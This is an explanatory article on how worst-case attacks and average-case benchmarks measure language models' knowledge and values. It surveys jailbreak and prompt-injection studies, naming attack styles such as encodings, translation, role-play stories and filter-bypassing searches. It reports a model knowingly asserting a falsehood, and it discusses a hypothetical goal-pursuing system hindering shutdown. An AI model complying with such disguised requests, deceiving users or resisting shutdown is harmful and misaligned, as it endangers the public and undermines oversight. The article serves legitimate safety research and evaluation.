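# Worst-case and average-case tests of language models' knowledge and values

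## The two standards and what they measure

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Two things evaluators test are a model's knowledge and whether it follows the rules its developer trained into it. They usually measure knowledge with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. To test whether a model follows its rules, they often use attacks, in which testers search for inputs that make it break one. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse.

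The two kinds of test can give very different pictures of the same model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, scored the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Security Stress Test*, a report by the research organization FAR.AI, found that attackers with little skill got past the same model's safeguards on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism 98–100% of the time in every domain. Together, the scores suggest that the model's knowledge is more robust than its values.

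But FAR.AI also gave the model undisguised harmful requests, and the model blocked all of them. On plain inputs, it was therefore better at following its rules than at answering science questions. The striking contrast is between accuracy on ordinary questions and rule-following under attack, and it includes no figure for accuracy on science questions under attack. That figure would help measure knowledge robustness, which is how well a model keeps giving the answers it normally gets right when someone chooses inputs to make it err. FAR.AI's attacks test value robustness, which is how well a model keeps acting on its trained values when someone chooses inputs to make it stop.

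### Knowledge and values as behavior

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in passages of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The model learns facts because they help it predict the text. For example, it predicts the next word after "the capital of Australia is" more accurately if its weights yield "Canberra". Over trillions of words, it learns a good deal of geography, chemistry and law this way. It also learns to continue scam emails, because the text includes them.

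In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good conduct and reward the answers that graders prefer. This shapes a text predictor into an assistant with particular values. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the aim of this stage as an assistant whose behavior fits a written constitution. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining and most of its refusals in post-training, although pretraining text is also full of moral opinion and post-training also improves skills such as coding.

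Here, "knowledge" and "values" both describe patterns in what a model does. A model knows a fact if it gives the right answer across the different ways people might ask. It has a value if it acts on that value across the situations where it applies. These definitions conveniently require no view on whether the model believes or cares about anything, but they also mean that one bad output can have several explanations.

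In the MASK benchmark, testers first get a model to state what it takes to be true, then push it to contradict that statement. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 contradicted itself more often than other recent Claude models. When instructed to assert that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, it noted in its written reasoning that the claim was false and the request low-harm, then made the claim anyway. Someone grading only the final text would record a factual error, though the fault lay in honesty. A lack of knowledge can also look like a fault in values. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that a model can comply with a safety rule only if it knows the rule and can apply it to the case at hand, including cases unlike any in its training. A model that helps with a disguised harmful request may have failed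 to recognize the harm.

### The two formulas

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input, and $y$ for the right response to it, whether that is a correct answer or a proper refusal. The loss $L(f(x),y)$ is a number for how bad the model's response is. In the simplest case it is 0 for an acceptable response and 1 for a failure. The average-case standard judges a model by its expected loss:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

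Here $D$ is a distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs drawn from it. With a loss of 0 or 1, $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the error rate. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 90% accuracy corresponds to an $R_{\text{avg}}$ of about 0.10 if $D$ is a distribution over questions like those in GPQA-Diamond.

The worst-case standard replaces the average with a maximum over a permitted set of inputs $C$:

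$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\max_{(x,y)\in C} L(f(x),y)$$

The set $C$ states the limits on the adversary, for example that the input must be text below a certain length. This is a harsh measure. With a loss of 0 or 1, a single failing input anywhere in $C$ brings the score to 1, however well the model does on everything else. Researchers who want a percentage therefore tend to take the maximum separately for each item and average the results, as in the formula that Zaremba and colleagues give for adversarial training:

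$$R_{\text{item}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{t\in T} L(f(t(x)),y)\Big]$$

$T$ is a set of transformations that leave the right response unchanged, such as rewording a question or surrounding it with irrelevant text. The items still come from $D$, but the adversary picks the most damaging version of each one.

The condition that $y$ stays the same is easy to meet for facts. No rewording of a question about Australia's capital that preserves its meaning makes Sydney correct. The condition is harder to meet for values, because a change of wording can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a safety policy may not define the boundary between the two. Developers also cannot list every transformation in $T$ in advance, because attackers keep inventing new ones.

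Worst-case and average-case scores both depend on the test items as well as the model. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) makes this point about programs that sort inputs into categories. Removing the worst example from the test set will probably change the worst-case score, but the mean also shifts if the set has too many easy or hard examples.

Some mathematical definitions of robustness fall between the two standards. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) relaxes the rule that any permitted alteration causing an error counts as a failure. It tolerates errors on a small fraction $\rho$ of the alterations, and a smaller $\rho$ makes the test stricter. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) replaces the adversary who searches every alteration with a "lazy" one who fixes a probability distribution over them. Both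 versions measure how likely a random alteration is to cause an error, so they suit accidents better than attacks, because attackers have no reason to choose at random.

### A search with a budget

In practice nobody computes the maximum for a language model. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in most practical settings, so no known method does it efficiently as the problem grows. Testers run an attack and stop when the attack budget runs out. The budget covers the queries, computing power, access and human effort an attacker may spend. What they measure is

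$$R_B(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(A_B(x)),y)\big]$$

where $A_B(x)$ is the most damaging version of $x$ that the attack finds within budget $B$. If the unaltered input counts as one of the tries, and the attack keeps to $T$, then

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)\le R_B(f)\le R_{\text{item}}(f)$$

The right-hand inequality matters most for interpreting published results. An attack gives a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't rule out a weakness that a better attack could find. Mathematical certificates can supply an upper bound, but Schwinn and colleagues judge that these methods face major obstacles at the scale of language models. The researchers also observed in early 2025 that automated attacks on language models did worse than human jailbreakers, so tests that used only automated attacks made models look more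 robust than they were.

Results for Claude Sonnet 5, one of the comparison models in Anthropic's system card, show how much the budget matters. Sonnet 5 answered 89.0% of questions correctly on Global MMLU, a general-knowledge test in 42 languages, and responded harmlessly to 96.67% of plainly harmful requests. The security company Gray Swan then attacked it in coding tasks with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads while working for someone else. (A prompt injection turns a model against its user, whereas a jailbreak usually comes from the user.) With 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded on 0.3% of attempts. A stronger attacker, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded on 19.47% of attempts against the same model, with the same number of attempts.

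The two tests estimate $R_B$ for different values of $B$, so their results do not show that Sonnet 5 became sixty times less robust. The attackers also differed in more than the number of queries, because the second had more training. Anthropic considers the setup deliberately generous to the attacker, who practices on the same scenarios used in the test. Someone attacking a real deployment usually cannot do that, and repeated attempts raise the chance of getting caught.

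Both of Gray Swan's attackers use optimized attacks, which improve their inputs step by step based on a model's responses. A static test replays a fixed script or a stored list of known attacks. It is cheaper and easier to repeat, but a model can do well on it and still be vulnerable to new attacks.

### What the scores count

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked items, on which the attacker gets the targeted behavior. It matters which one is reported, because the two can differ widely. Sonnet 5's success rate was 0.3% of attempts but 17.5% of scenarios (7 of 40), because one success in 200 tries is enough to count a scenario as broken.

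For factual questions researchers more often use the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons under misleading pressure:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{items right before pressure and wrong after it}}{\text{items right before pressure}}$$

The flip rate's denominator depends on baseline accuracy, the share of items the model gets right before any pressure. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and changes 90 of those answers under pressure. Its flip rate is 10%, and its accuracy falls to 81% if no wrong answers turn right. Under the same condition, a weaker model that starts with 500 correct answers and changes 50 also has a flip rate of 10%, but its accuracy falls to 45%. Accuracy after the attack therefore doesn't separate baseline accuracy from resistance to pressure.

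It is also much easier to judge whether an attack has succeeded when the test concerns facts. Zaremba and colleagues attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini models on arithmetic and on safety rules. In the arithmetic tasks, the attacker tried to make the model output 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer, so a simple check could show whether the attack had worked. With harmful requests, even human graders often struggled to agree on whether a response broke the policy. When the models used more computing power for reasoning, attacks on the clear-cut tasks generally succeeded less often, and in many cases hardly ever. On the harmful requests, attackers kept finding phrasings for which an answer did not clearly violate the policy. Some of the apparent weakness in values in such results may therefore be due to vague rules.

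### Failing by breaking and failing competently

The formulas specify how testers choose inputs, but they don't distinguish between kinds of failure. A loss of 1 can stand for gibberish or for something skillful and harmful. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) draws this distinction for systems that have learned through training to pursue goals. In a situation unlike those it trained on, such a system may break and achieve little, or it may competently pursue an objective other than the one its designers intended. Mikulik thought the second failure more dangerous in general, because a capable enough system might, for example, hinder people who tried to shut it down.

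More robustness is therefore not always better. If the objective has gone wrong, people may prefer a system that gets totally confused to one that stays competent. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey gave what they describe as the first explicit demonstrations of this competent kind of failure. Their agents, which learned by trial and reward, kept their skills in new surroundings but used them to pursue the wrong objective.

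Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the two dimensions separately, and readers discussed the problem in the comments on *2-D Robustness*. One asked why an image classifier that mislabels a panda has failed in capability, when its objective could just as well be "classify pandas accurately". Another replied that any failing system can be redescribed as perfectly pursuing some odd goal, so behavior alone can't distinguish capability from objective without further assumptions. But the commenter added that people usually have more evidence, because they can try a different prompt or a little more training and see whether the right behavior appears. That seems correct, and it means the distinction is only as reliable as those experiments.

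Mikulik's distinction fits language models only loosely. A jailbreak is useful only if the model keeps its skills, so a successful one looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal, while an arithmetic mistake under pressure looks more like a loss of competence. But Mikulik was writing about unfamiliar situations in general, which need not involve an adversary, and a jailbroken model typically serves the attacker's goal and need not have a hidden goal of its own.

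### Two disputes

Researchers dispute whether the gap between models' knowledge and values is real. Some hold that capabilities generalize further than alignment, which would mean that values should fail first even under equal pressure. The rival explanation is that knowledge has mostly been tested with ordinary questions, and values by determined attackers. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) suggested that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average-case capabilities. Part of its evidence was that superhuman systems such as the game-playing program AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to attack, which is a weakness in capability. The direct way to separate the explanations is a matched test, which applies the same kind and amount of pressure to the same model's factual and value-laden answers.

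The other dispute is over which standard should count when the possible harm is catastrophic. One reason to care about the worst case is that a single ruinous failure barely changes an average over millions of good answers. But a failure that takes a specially trained attacker 200 attempts to produce may reveal little about what a model does when nobody is attacking it, and a model with a subtly wrong objective could do damage on ordinary inputs.

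## The case that values are less robust than knowledge

The best-known statement of the view that capabilities generalize further than alignment is *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares expected the skills of future AI systems to carry over to domains far outside their training, such as bioengineering, but their good behavior to fail there. He called this the "sharp left turn".

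Soares's reason is that a system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, just as every case of adding up apples follows the same laws of arithmetic. A system that starts to become competent therefore tends to slide toward the same general competence, which Soares compares to falling into a well. But that competence can serve many different objectives, and no similar pull draws the system toward the ones its developers had in mind. His main example is evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but it produced people with hunger and sexual desire. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms instead of pursuing reproduction for its own sake.

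A similar argument concerns how training corrects errors in a language model's facts and values. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will make bad predictions about embassies, elections and maps, and all of those errors push its weights toward Canberra. But suppose a model has learned to refuse requests that resemble the ones graders marked as harmful, when the intended rule was to avoid helping people do serious harm. As long as the harmful requests in training look alike, both rules earn the same reward, so training cannot correct the wrong one.

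This argument is weaker than it looks. Pretraining corrects a model toward what people write, which includes popular mistakes. People also write a great deal about right and wrong, so pretraining corrects the model's picture of human morality too. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, has a section on the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. One argument for it is that models learn human values easily from so much data, while acting effectively in the world is hard.

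Soares would reply that knowing what people value is different from acting on it. He wrote in 2022 that a model's ability to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions was not much evidence either way. He also conceded that, because he expects the failure only after a jump in ability, good behavior before the jump can't count against his view. For the same reason, it is hard to count today's chatbots as evidence for it. Those who think the gap between knowing and acting is already visible point to jailbreaks.

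### Jailbreaks as evidence about values

The most direct version of that argument is *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Inner misalignment means that training rewards the right behavior, but the model learns a different objective that produces this behavior only in situations like those in training. Alignment by default is the hope that capable models will pick up human values more or less naturally, because those values appear throughout the text they learn from.

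The author tests that hope on the rule that models should not help users do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm. This rule should be easy to learn because it is simple and examples of it are abundant in the training data. Companies also reinforce it heavily in post-training and have strong commercial and legal reasons to get it right. A confused training signal can't explain failures either, since no grader rewarded instructions for making sarin. The author considers only flagrant requests, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or help with hacking a hospital, to exclude borderline cases.

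A model that has read the internet can tell that people would disapprove of such requests, and the author adds that models apparently know this even while jailbroken. Yet models have complied when someone translated the request into a less common language, put it in the past tense, encoded it or placed it inside a data file. These changes would not confuse a person who understood the rule. When companies patch one trick, jailbreakers find another, and they break new models within days. The author concludes that the models probably understood the rule but learned to act on narrow proxies for it, so they refuse only requests like those in training.

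There is good evidence that models recognize harmful requests, at least before an attack. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's technical report on the safeguards of leading models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) asked the models whether they considered the undisguised test requests harmful. In chemistry and explosives, where the outside experts had disagreed most about how harmful the requests were, every model judged almost every request harmful and refused it. Whether models still recognize the harm once an attacker disguises the request is partly a question about what happens inside the network.

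A skeptic might call all this merely an adversarial robustness failure, like an image classifier mistaking a panda for something else. The author replies in a footnote that the label doesn't fit well because the models "seem to know the rule and break it anyway." This is a fair reply if the models know the rule at the moment they break it. If the disguise hides the harm from them, their failure is much closer to the classifier's, and the evidence for a separate weakness in values largely disappears.

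Commenters disagreed about the claim that patches don't end the problem. One wrote that Yotam Wolf and colleagues had proved jailbreaks unavoidable, because a long enough prompt could make any possible behavior almost certain. After rereading the paper, this commenter withdrew the claim about near-certainty. Another objected that the existence of a damaging input is little evidence about whether defense is feasible. Every cryptographic system has such an input, the right password, and is secure because the password is too hard to find. It seems right to judge patches the same way, by whether they have made jailbreaks hard to find.

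### How well refusals hold in 2026

Some models have become harder to jailbreak for some requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one for certain kinds of request. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's testers getting hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

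The leader of those testers, Xander Davies, explained in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the gains came from companies investing in defenses against a subset of misuse requests. Other requests are much easier to jailbreak, so a model can look robust in the developer's report while people post its toxic output online. This fits the LessWrong author's picture fairly well, because a model that had learned the general rule shouldn't need protecting one topic at a time.

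Published defenses have done far worse against adapted attacks than in their first evaluations. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations of most of them had found success rates near zero. Two defenses that relied on careful prompting let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they were testing whether the defenses could be relied on, not how much computation it takes to beat them.

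Figures for commercial models in 2026 are much lower. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. In the strongest attack, another language model writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising ones and revises them based on the target's replies. A persuasion attack reframes the request once, without feedback, and other attacks use fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response as harmful.

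| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The bottom row is a problem for the LessWrong argument. Several of the tricks its author lists as proof that models "still don't get it" are fixed disguises of this kind, and they had almost stopped working against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In another footnote, the author anticipates something like this, writing that solving jailbreaks after years of trial and error would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.

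Fixed tricks also still work on some other companies' models. Timm and colleagues built 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced tester. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). Of the 500 guided attacks, 385 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding a universal attack by random search would cost $58 for Grok and more than $14,000 for either of the two strongest models, if one exists.

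Those tests left out attacks that adapt to the target, which can be much more effective. On *aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated safety tests where a higher score means more resistance, Google's Gemini 3 scored 94.9 against a collection of known jailbreaks but 20 against a single adaptive attack. GPT-5 scored 98.8 and 75 on the same two tests, and Claude 4.5 scored 99.5 and 96.

A determined attacker can still get something harmful out of every model in these studies that faced an adaptive attack, but the strongest of these models resist most attempts. Franco's rates are lower bounds because the search was shallow and no human took part, and the history of the 12 defenses is a good reason to be cautious about low rates. It is also unclear whether attacks this different can be compared at all.

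It is also unclear how much of this resistance comes from the models' values. Timm and colleagues note that companies hosting their own models usually add defenses on top of safety training. These include filters that check requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. A filter can stop a harmful answer that safety training would not have prevented. In Franco's tests, Fable 5 replied to 56.1% of the adaptive search attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that did get an answer, the attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate on both models, 9.7% and 10.1%. If filters caused many of the missing replies, the case for fragile values is stronger than the headline rates suggest. However, Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, scored 99 against the adaptive attack in *aiXamine*, and outside filters are a less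 likely explanation for that score.

### What a jailbroken model still knows

The best argument that values are less robust than knowledge starts from the common observation that jailbreaking a model doesn't make it stupid. The forbidden chemistry it gives is often correct. A single input has therefore overridden the model's values and left its knowledge intact, which looks like the direct comparison that separate tests of knowledge and values can't provide.

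Checking whether the facts really survive is harder than it sounds, because grading a weapon recipe takes an expert and there is usually no unrestricted version of the model to compare with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and graded the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that goes missing:

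$$\text{JTax}=\frac{\text{BaseUtil}-\text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak got an answer. A tax of 0 means the jailbroken model is as accurate as the original.

The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied enormously between attacks. Showing the model many examples of compliance reduced its accuracy by almost nothing. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by up to 91%, which would take it from its normal 93.9% to about 8% on the problems it answered. An attack's success rate had no clear relation to how much it reduced accuracy, and the largest Llama lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

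A ban on arithmetic is arguably not a value, so the researchers also reworded mathematics problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, which Claude 3.5 Haiku's real safety training would lead it to refuse. As a control, they reworded the same problems to involve unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those that Claude still solved. Some jailbreaks got answers to more than 99% of the bomb and drug versions, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Jailbreaks of early 2025 models therefore only sometimes left accuracy intact.

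Later models keep more of their capabilities when jailbroken. In an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, allowed its maximum amount of reasoning, lost 7.7%. Much of the improvement seems to come from decoding, since 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher and the stronger models can read ciphers that the weaker ones cannot. Recall also suffered less than reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 12.0% on the questions that depend least on reasoning and 21.8% on those that depend on it most.

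This result supports the view that knowledge is more robust than values, but the study's design favors it. For each jailbreak and set of questions, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting for the answer, such as asking the model to reason step by step or to criticize its own first attempt, and reported the best score. That is sensible in a study of misuse, because a real attacker would also want the right answer. However, it means that the study tests values under close to the worst case, using the inputs that most damage refusals, but tests knowledge under the best case, using the prompts that least damage accuracy.

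The everyday observation has the same problem. Jailbreakers keep the inputs that produce useful answers and discard the ones that produce nonsense, so the famous jailbreaks will be those that leave the model's knowledge intact. A matched test would also need an attacker who searches for inputs that make a model give wrong answers while still refusing harmful requests.

Some details of the Anthropic study also limit what it can show about values. It used jailbreaks that follow a fixed template, which left out attacks that use another model to rewrite the prompt. Those attacks were among the ones that reduced accuracy most in Nikolić and colleagues' experiments, and one of them was the most successful in Franco's. The most striking result in Zhu and colleagues comes from an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which got 92–100% of harmful biology questions past Anthropic's filters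 and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. But this method works on the filter, and the researchers suspect that the model ignores the added text and answers the question. If so, the attack didn't affect the model's values, and the result doesn't show that they are less robust than its knowledge.

The argument does show that a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing without doing much damage to its knowledge. If jailbreaks worked by disrupting the model in general, its answers would get worse on all kinds of questions, and in the strongest models they mostly don't. The evidence is less clear for long tasks. In a preliminary experiment on tasks with many steps, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful by an average of 40%.

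### Other readings of a jailbreak

Even when a jailbreak works and the answer is correct, people disagree about what has failed. One commenter on the LessWrong post compared a jailbroken model to the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, who has sound morals but destroys a planet because his superiors have falsely told him that the battle is a simulation. The reply was that jailbreaks don't generally work by making a model believe something false, because the model knows that the request is bad.

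Another commenter disagreed, noting that many jailbreaks tell a story that would justify answering if it were true, such as one about a grieving grandchild who already knows the recipe by heart. In this commenter's view, the model is a "sucker" that believes a story almost no person would, then makes a reasonable moral decision based on it. The commenter even took the success of such stories as a sign that models have a moral system, since a moral excuse would be useless against a model without one. The other side pointed to jailbreaks made of gibberish, which contain no story to believe. The commenter accepted that these exist but thought that human jailbreakers mostly use attacks people can understand. The commenter also observed that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak usually weakens it, so the story can't be the only reason it works.

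For Fable 5.1, the newest model in the study, Franco's results give some support to the view that jailbreaks work by deceiving the model, because a single persuasive reframing worked almost as often as a full adaptive search. But persuasion need not involve a lie, and it hardly ever worked on Fable 5. If deception does explain a large share of jailbreaks, those jailbreaks would count as evidence of fragile knowledge, because a model that accepts an absurd story is mistaken about the facts.

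Developers train models to be both helpful and harmless, and these aims often conflict. Another reading is that jailbreaks may confuse a model about how to trade one off against the other without turning it evil. If so, jailbreaks should become rarer as models get more capable. The LessWrong author's examples are a good reply to the claim about confusion, because no sensible balance between helpfulness and harm favors giving a stranger a nerve agent. FAR.AI's experts likewise screened the more technical half of the leaderboard's requests for ones with little or no legitimate use, and two leading models still complied with most of the requests in some areas.

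The pattern of failures partly fits the trade-off reading. The persuasion attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation, a subject where advice and abuse can look alike. But Opus 4.8's worst category under adaptive search was child safety, at 18.6%, where the balance should be easy to strike. Fable 5.1 is newer than Fable 5 and did worse, which seems to count against the prediction that greater capability will help. However, Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer model, so the comparison isn't clean. In Davies's account, robustness comes from spending money on particular kinds of request, so it doesn't sound like a by-product of intelligence either.

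The commenter who called models suckers also objected to the idea of a model's values. A language model can imitate many characters, and the polite assistant is just the one that post-training makes most likely. Some jailbreaks bring out a different character that follows no rules. The assistant's values are then intact, but the assistant is no longer answering. On this view, it makes sense to ask whether a particular character is aligned, but not whether the language model is.

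The post's author accepted that it makes more sense to speak of alignment at the level of characters, but replied that the safety of the model as a whole is what matters. Alignment by default would have to mean that developers can easily train an aligned character and easily make it dominant, even against realistic attacks. The author regards jailbreaks as strong evidence against the second claim and weaker evidence against the first. The commenter agreed about the second claim and pointed to research on holding a model to its assistant character.

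That exchange mostly settles what jailbreaks mean for safety, but it leaves open how values compare with knowledge. Changing the character a model plays can change the facts it states as well as the values it expresses. A model playing a flat-earther, for example, will get the shape of the Earth wrong. Jailbreakers, however, look for a character who has no scruples and knows a lot of chemistry.

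## The case that the gap comes from how it is measured

Jailbreakers search much harder for a model's failures than people who run science benchmarks do. If this difference in effort is large enough, it could produce the whole gap between values and knowledge, even in a model whose facts and values are equally fragile.

The usual tests of knowledge and values differ in how testers choose the inputs, how they combine repeated attempts, and how clearly they can tell success from failure. Researchers have studied each of these differences, but mostly to compare one jailbreak with another, or language models with older systems. They don't claim that the differences explain the gap between knowledge and values, so that explanation is an inference from their findings.

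### Sampled, selected and optimized inputs

A tester can sample questions from ordinary use, select questions because they are hard, or optimize questions to make the model being tested fail. GPQA-Diamond consists of questions selected for difficulty. Selection lowers a model's score, but it isn't an attack, because every model gets the same questions and nobody rewords the ones a model answers correctly. The tests in which models' values look weakest use optimized inputs, or at least many tricks that worked on earlier models.

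Attackers of language models also have unusual freedom. Schwinn and colleagues point out that in earlier research on image classifiers, an attacker could usually change a picture only slightly. Without that limit, the attacker could swap the picture for a different one. Most jailbreak studies set no such limit, so an attacker can surround a request with pages of fiction. A comparable test of knowledge would let testers surround a chemistry question with invented evidence and fake experts, as long as the right answer stayed the same.

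Optimized inputs can break answers that have nothing to do with values. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* describes how FAR.AI researchers attacked fairly small language models that classified emails as spam or ordinary mail, or film reviews as positive or negative. They ended each text with ten words or word fragments chosen to cause a mistake, which left the correct label unchanged. Larger models tended to resist the attacks better, but the effect was so weak that chance differences in training could outweigh a doubling in size. Size helped much more reliably once the researchers also trained the models on attacked examples.

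### The attack on KataGo

The best-known case of a skill failing under attack is that of KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. Nobody trained it to refuse anything, so loosely held values can't explain its failures.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and it learned only from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of games.

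The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by getting the program to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo does not detect. Human experts learned this method and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied this defense and two others:

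- Training on the attack's positions cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%. The researchers then trained the adversary further, using 8% as much computing power as the defense had taken, and it won 92% of games.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense produced a program that could beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games against it at a superhuman level of search.
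- A Go program built on a different kind of neural network lost to the same kind of attack.

A program can therefore play superbly on average and still have a terrible worst case, and a patch for one attack may do little against a close variant. Jailbreaks of language models have a similar history, but the cause may not be the same. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's blind spot comes from learning against a single opponent identical to itself, while language models learn from text by a vast number of different people.

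FAR.AI's best guess in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* was much broader than results like these. It was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every machine learning system of the time that did anything non-trivial. Its figures for image classifiers show the general pattern. The best system labeled 91.0% of ordinary test images correctly. A leading defense could guarantee the right label for 77.8% of images if an attacker made a tiny change, and for 54.6% if the change was three times as large but still invisible to people.

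If FAR.AI is right that worst-case performance lags average-case capability in all machine learning, the fall from near-perfect refusal on plain requests to frequent failure under attack may not reveal anything special about values. The lag could still be much larger for some abilities than for others. FAR.AI's researchers acknowledged evidence against their view, including that greater capability often improves robustness. In 2023 they gave a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transformed society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it never would be.

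### One success in a hundred tries

Testers of knowledge usually ask each question once and report the share of right answers. Testers of values often let an attacker try many times and count the attack as a success if any try works. When each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 95% of tries and refuses a harmful request on 99%. On a single try, it is five times as likely to get the question wrong as to comply with the request. Over 100 tries, it has a 99.4% chance of giving at least one wrong answer ($1 - 0.95^{100}$) and a 63% chance of complying at least once ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). A report that gave its accuracy for one try and its attack success rate for 100 would show 95% accuracy and 63% attack success, which would make its values look far weaker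 than its knowledge.

The same formula can make a weak skill look strong. Researchers often measure ability in mathematics and coding with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. A model that solves each problem on only 5% of tries has a pass@100 of 99.4%.

| Behavior on each try | Score on one try | Score if one success in 100 is enough | Score if one failure in 100 is too many |
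|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer 95% of the time | 95% | nearly 100% | 0.6% |
| Proper refusal 99% of the time | 99% | nearly 100% | 36.6% |
| Right answer 5% of the time | 5% | 99.4% | nearly 0% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that pass@k and the attack success rate over $k$ tries are the same calculation. Both give full credit if an event happens in at least one of the $k$ tries, however rare it is. The event is a right answer in mathematics and a broken rule in a jailbreak test. We can infer from this that more tries make a model look both more capable and less safe.

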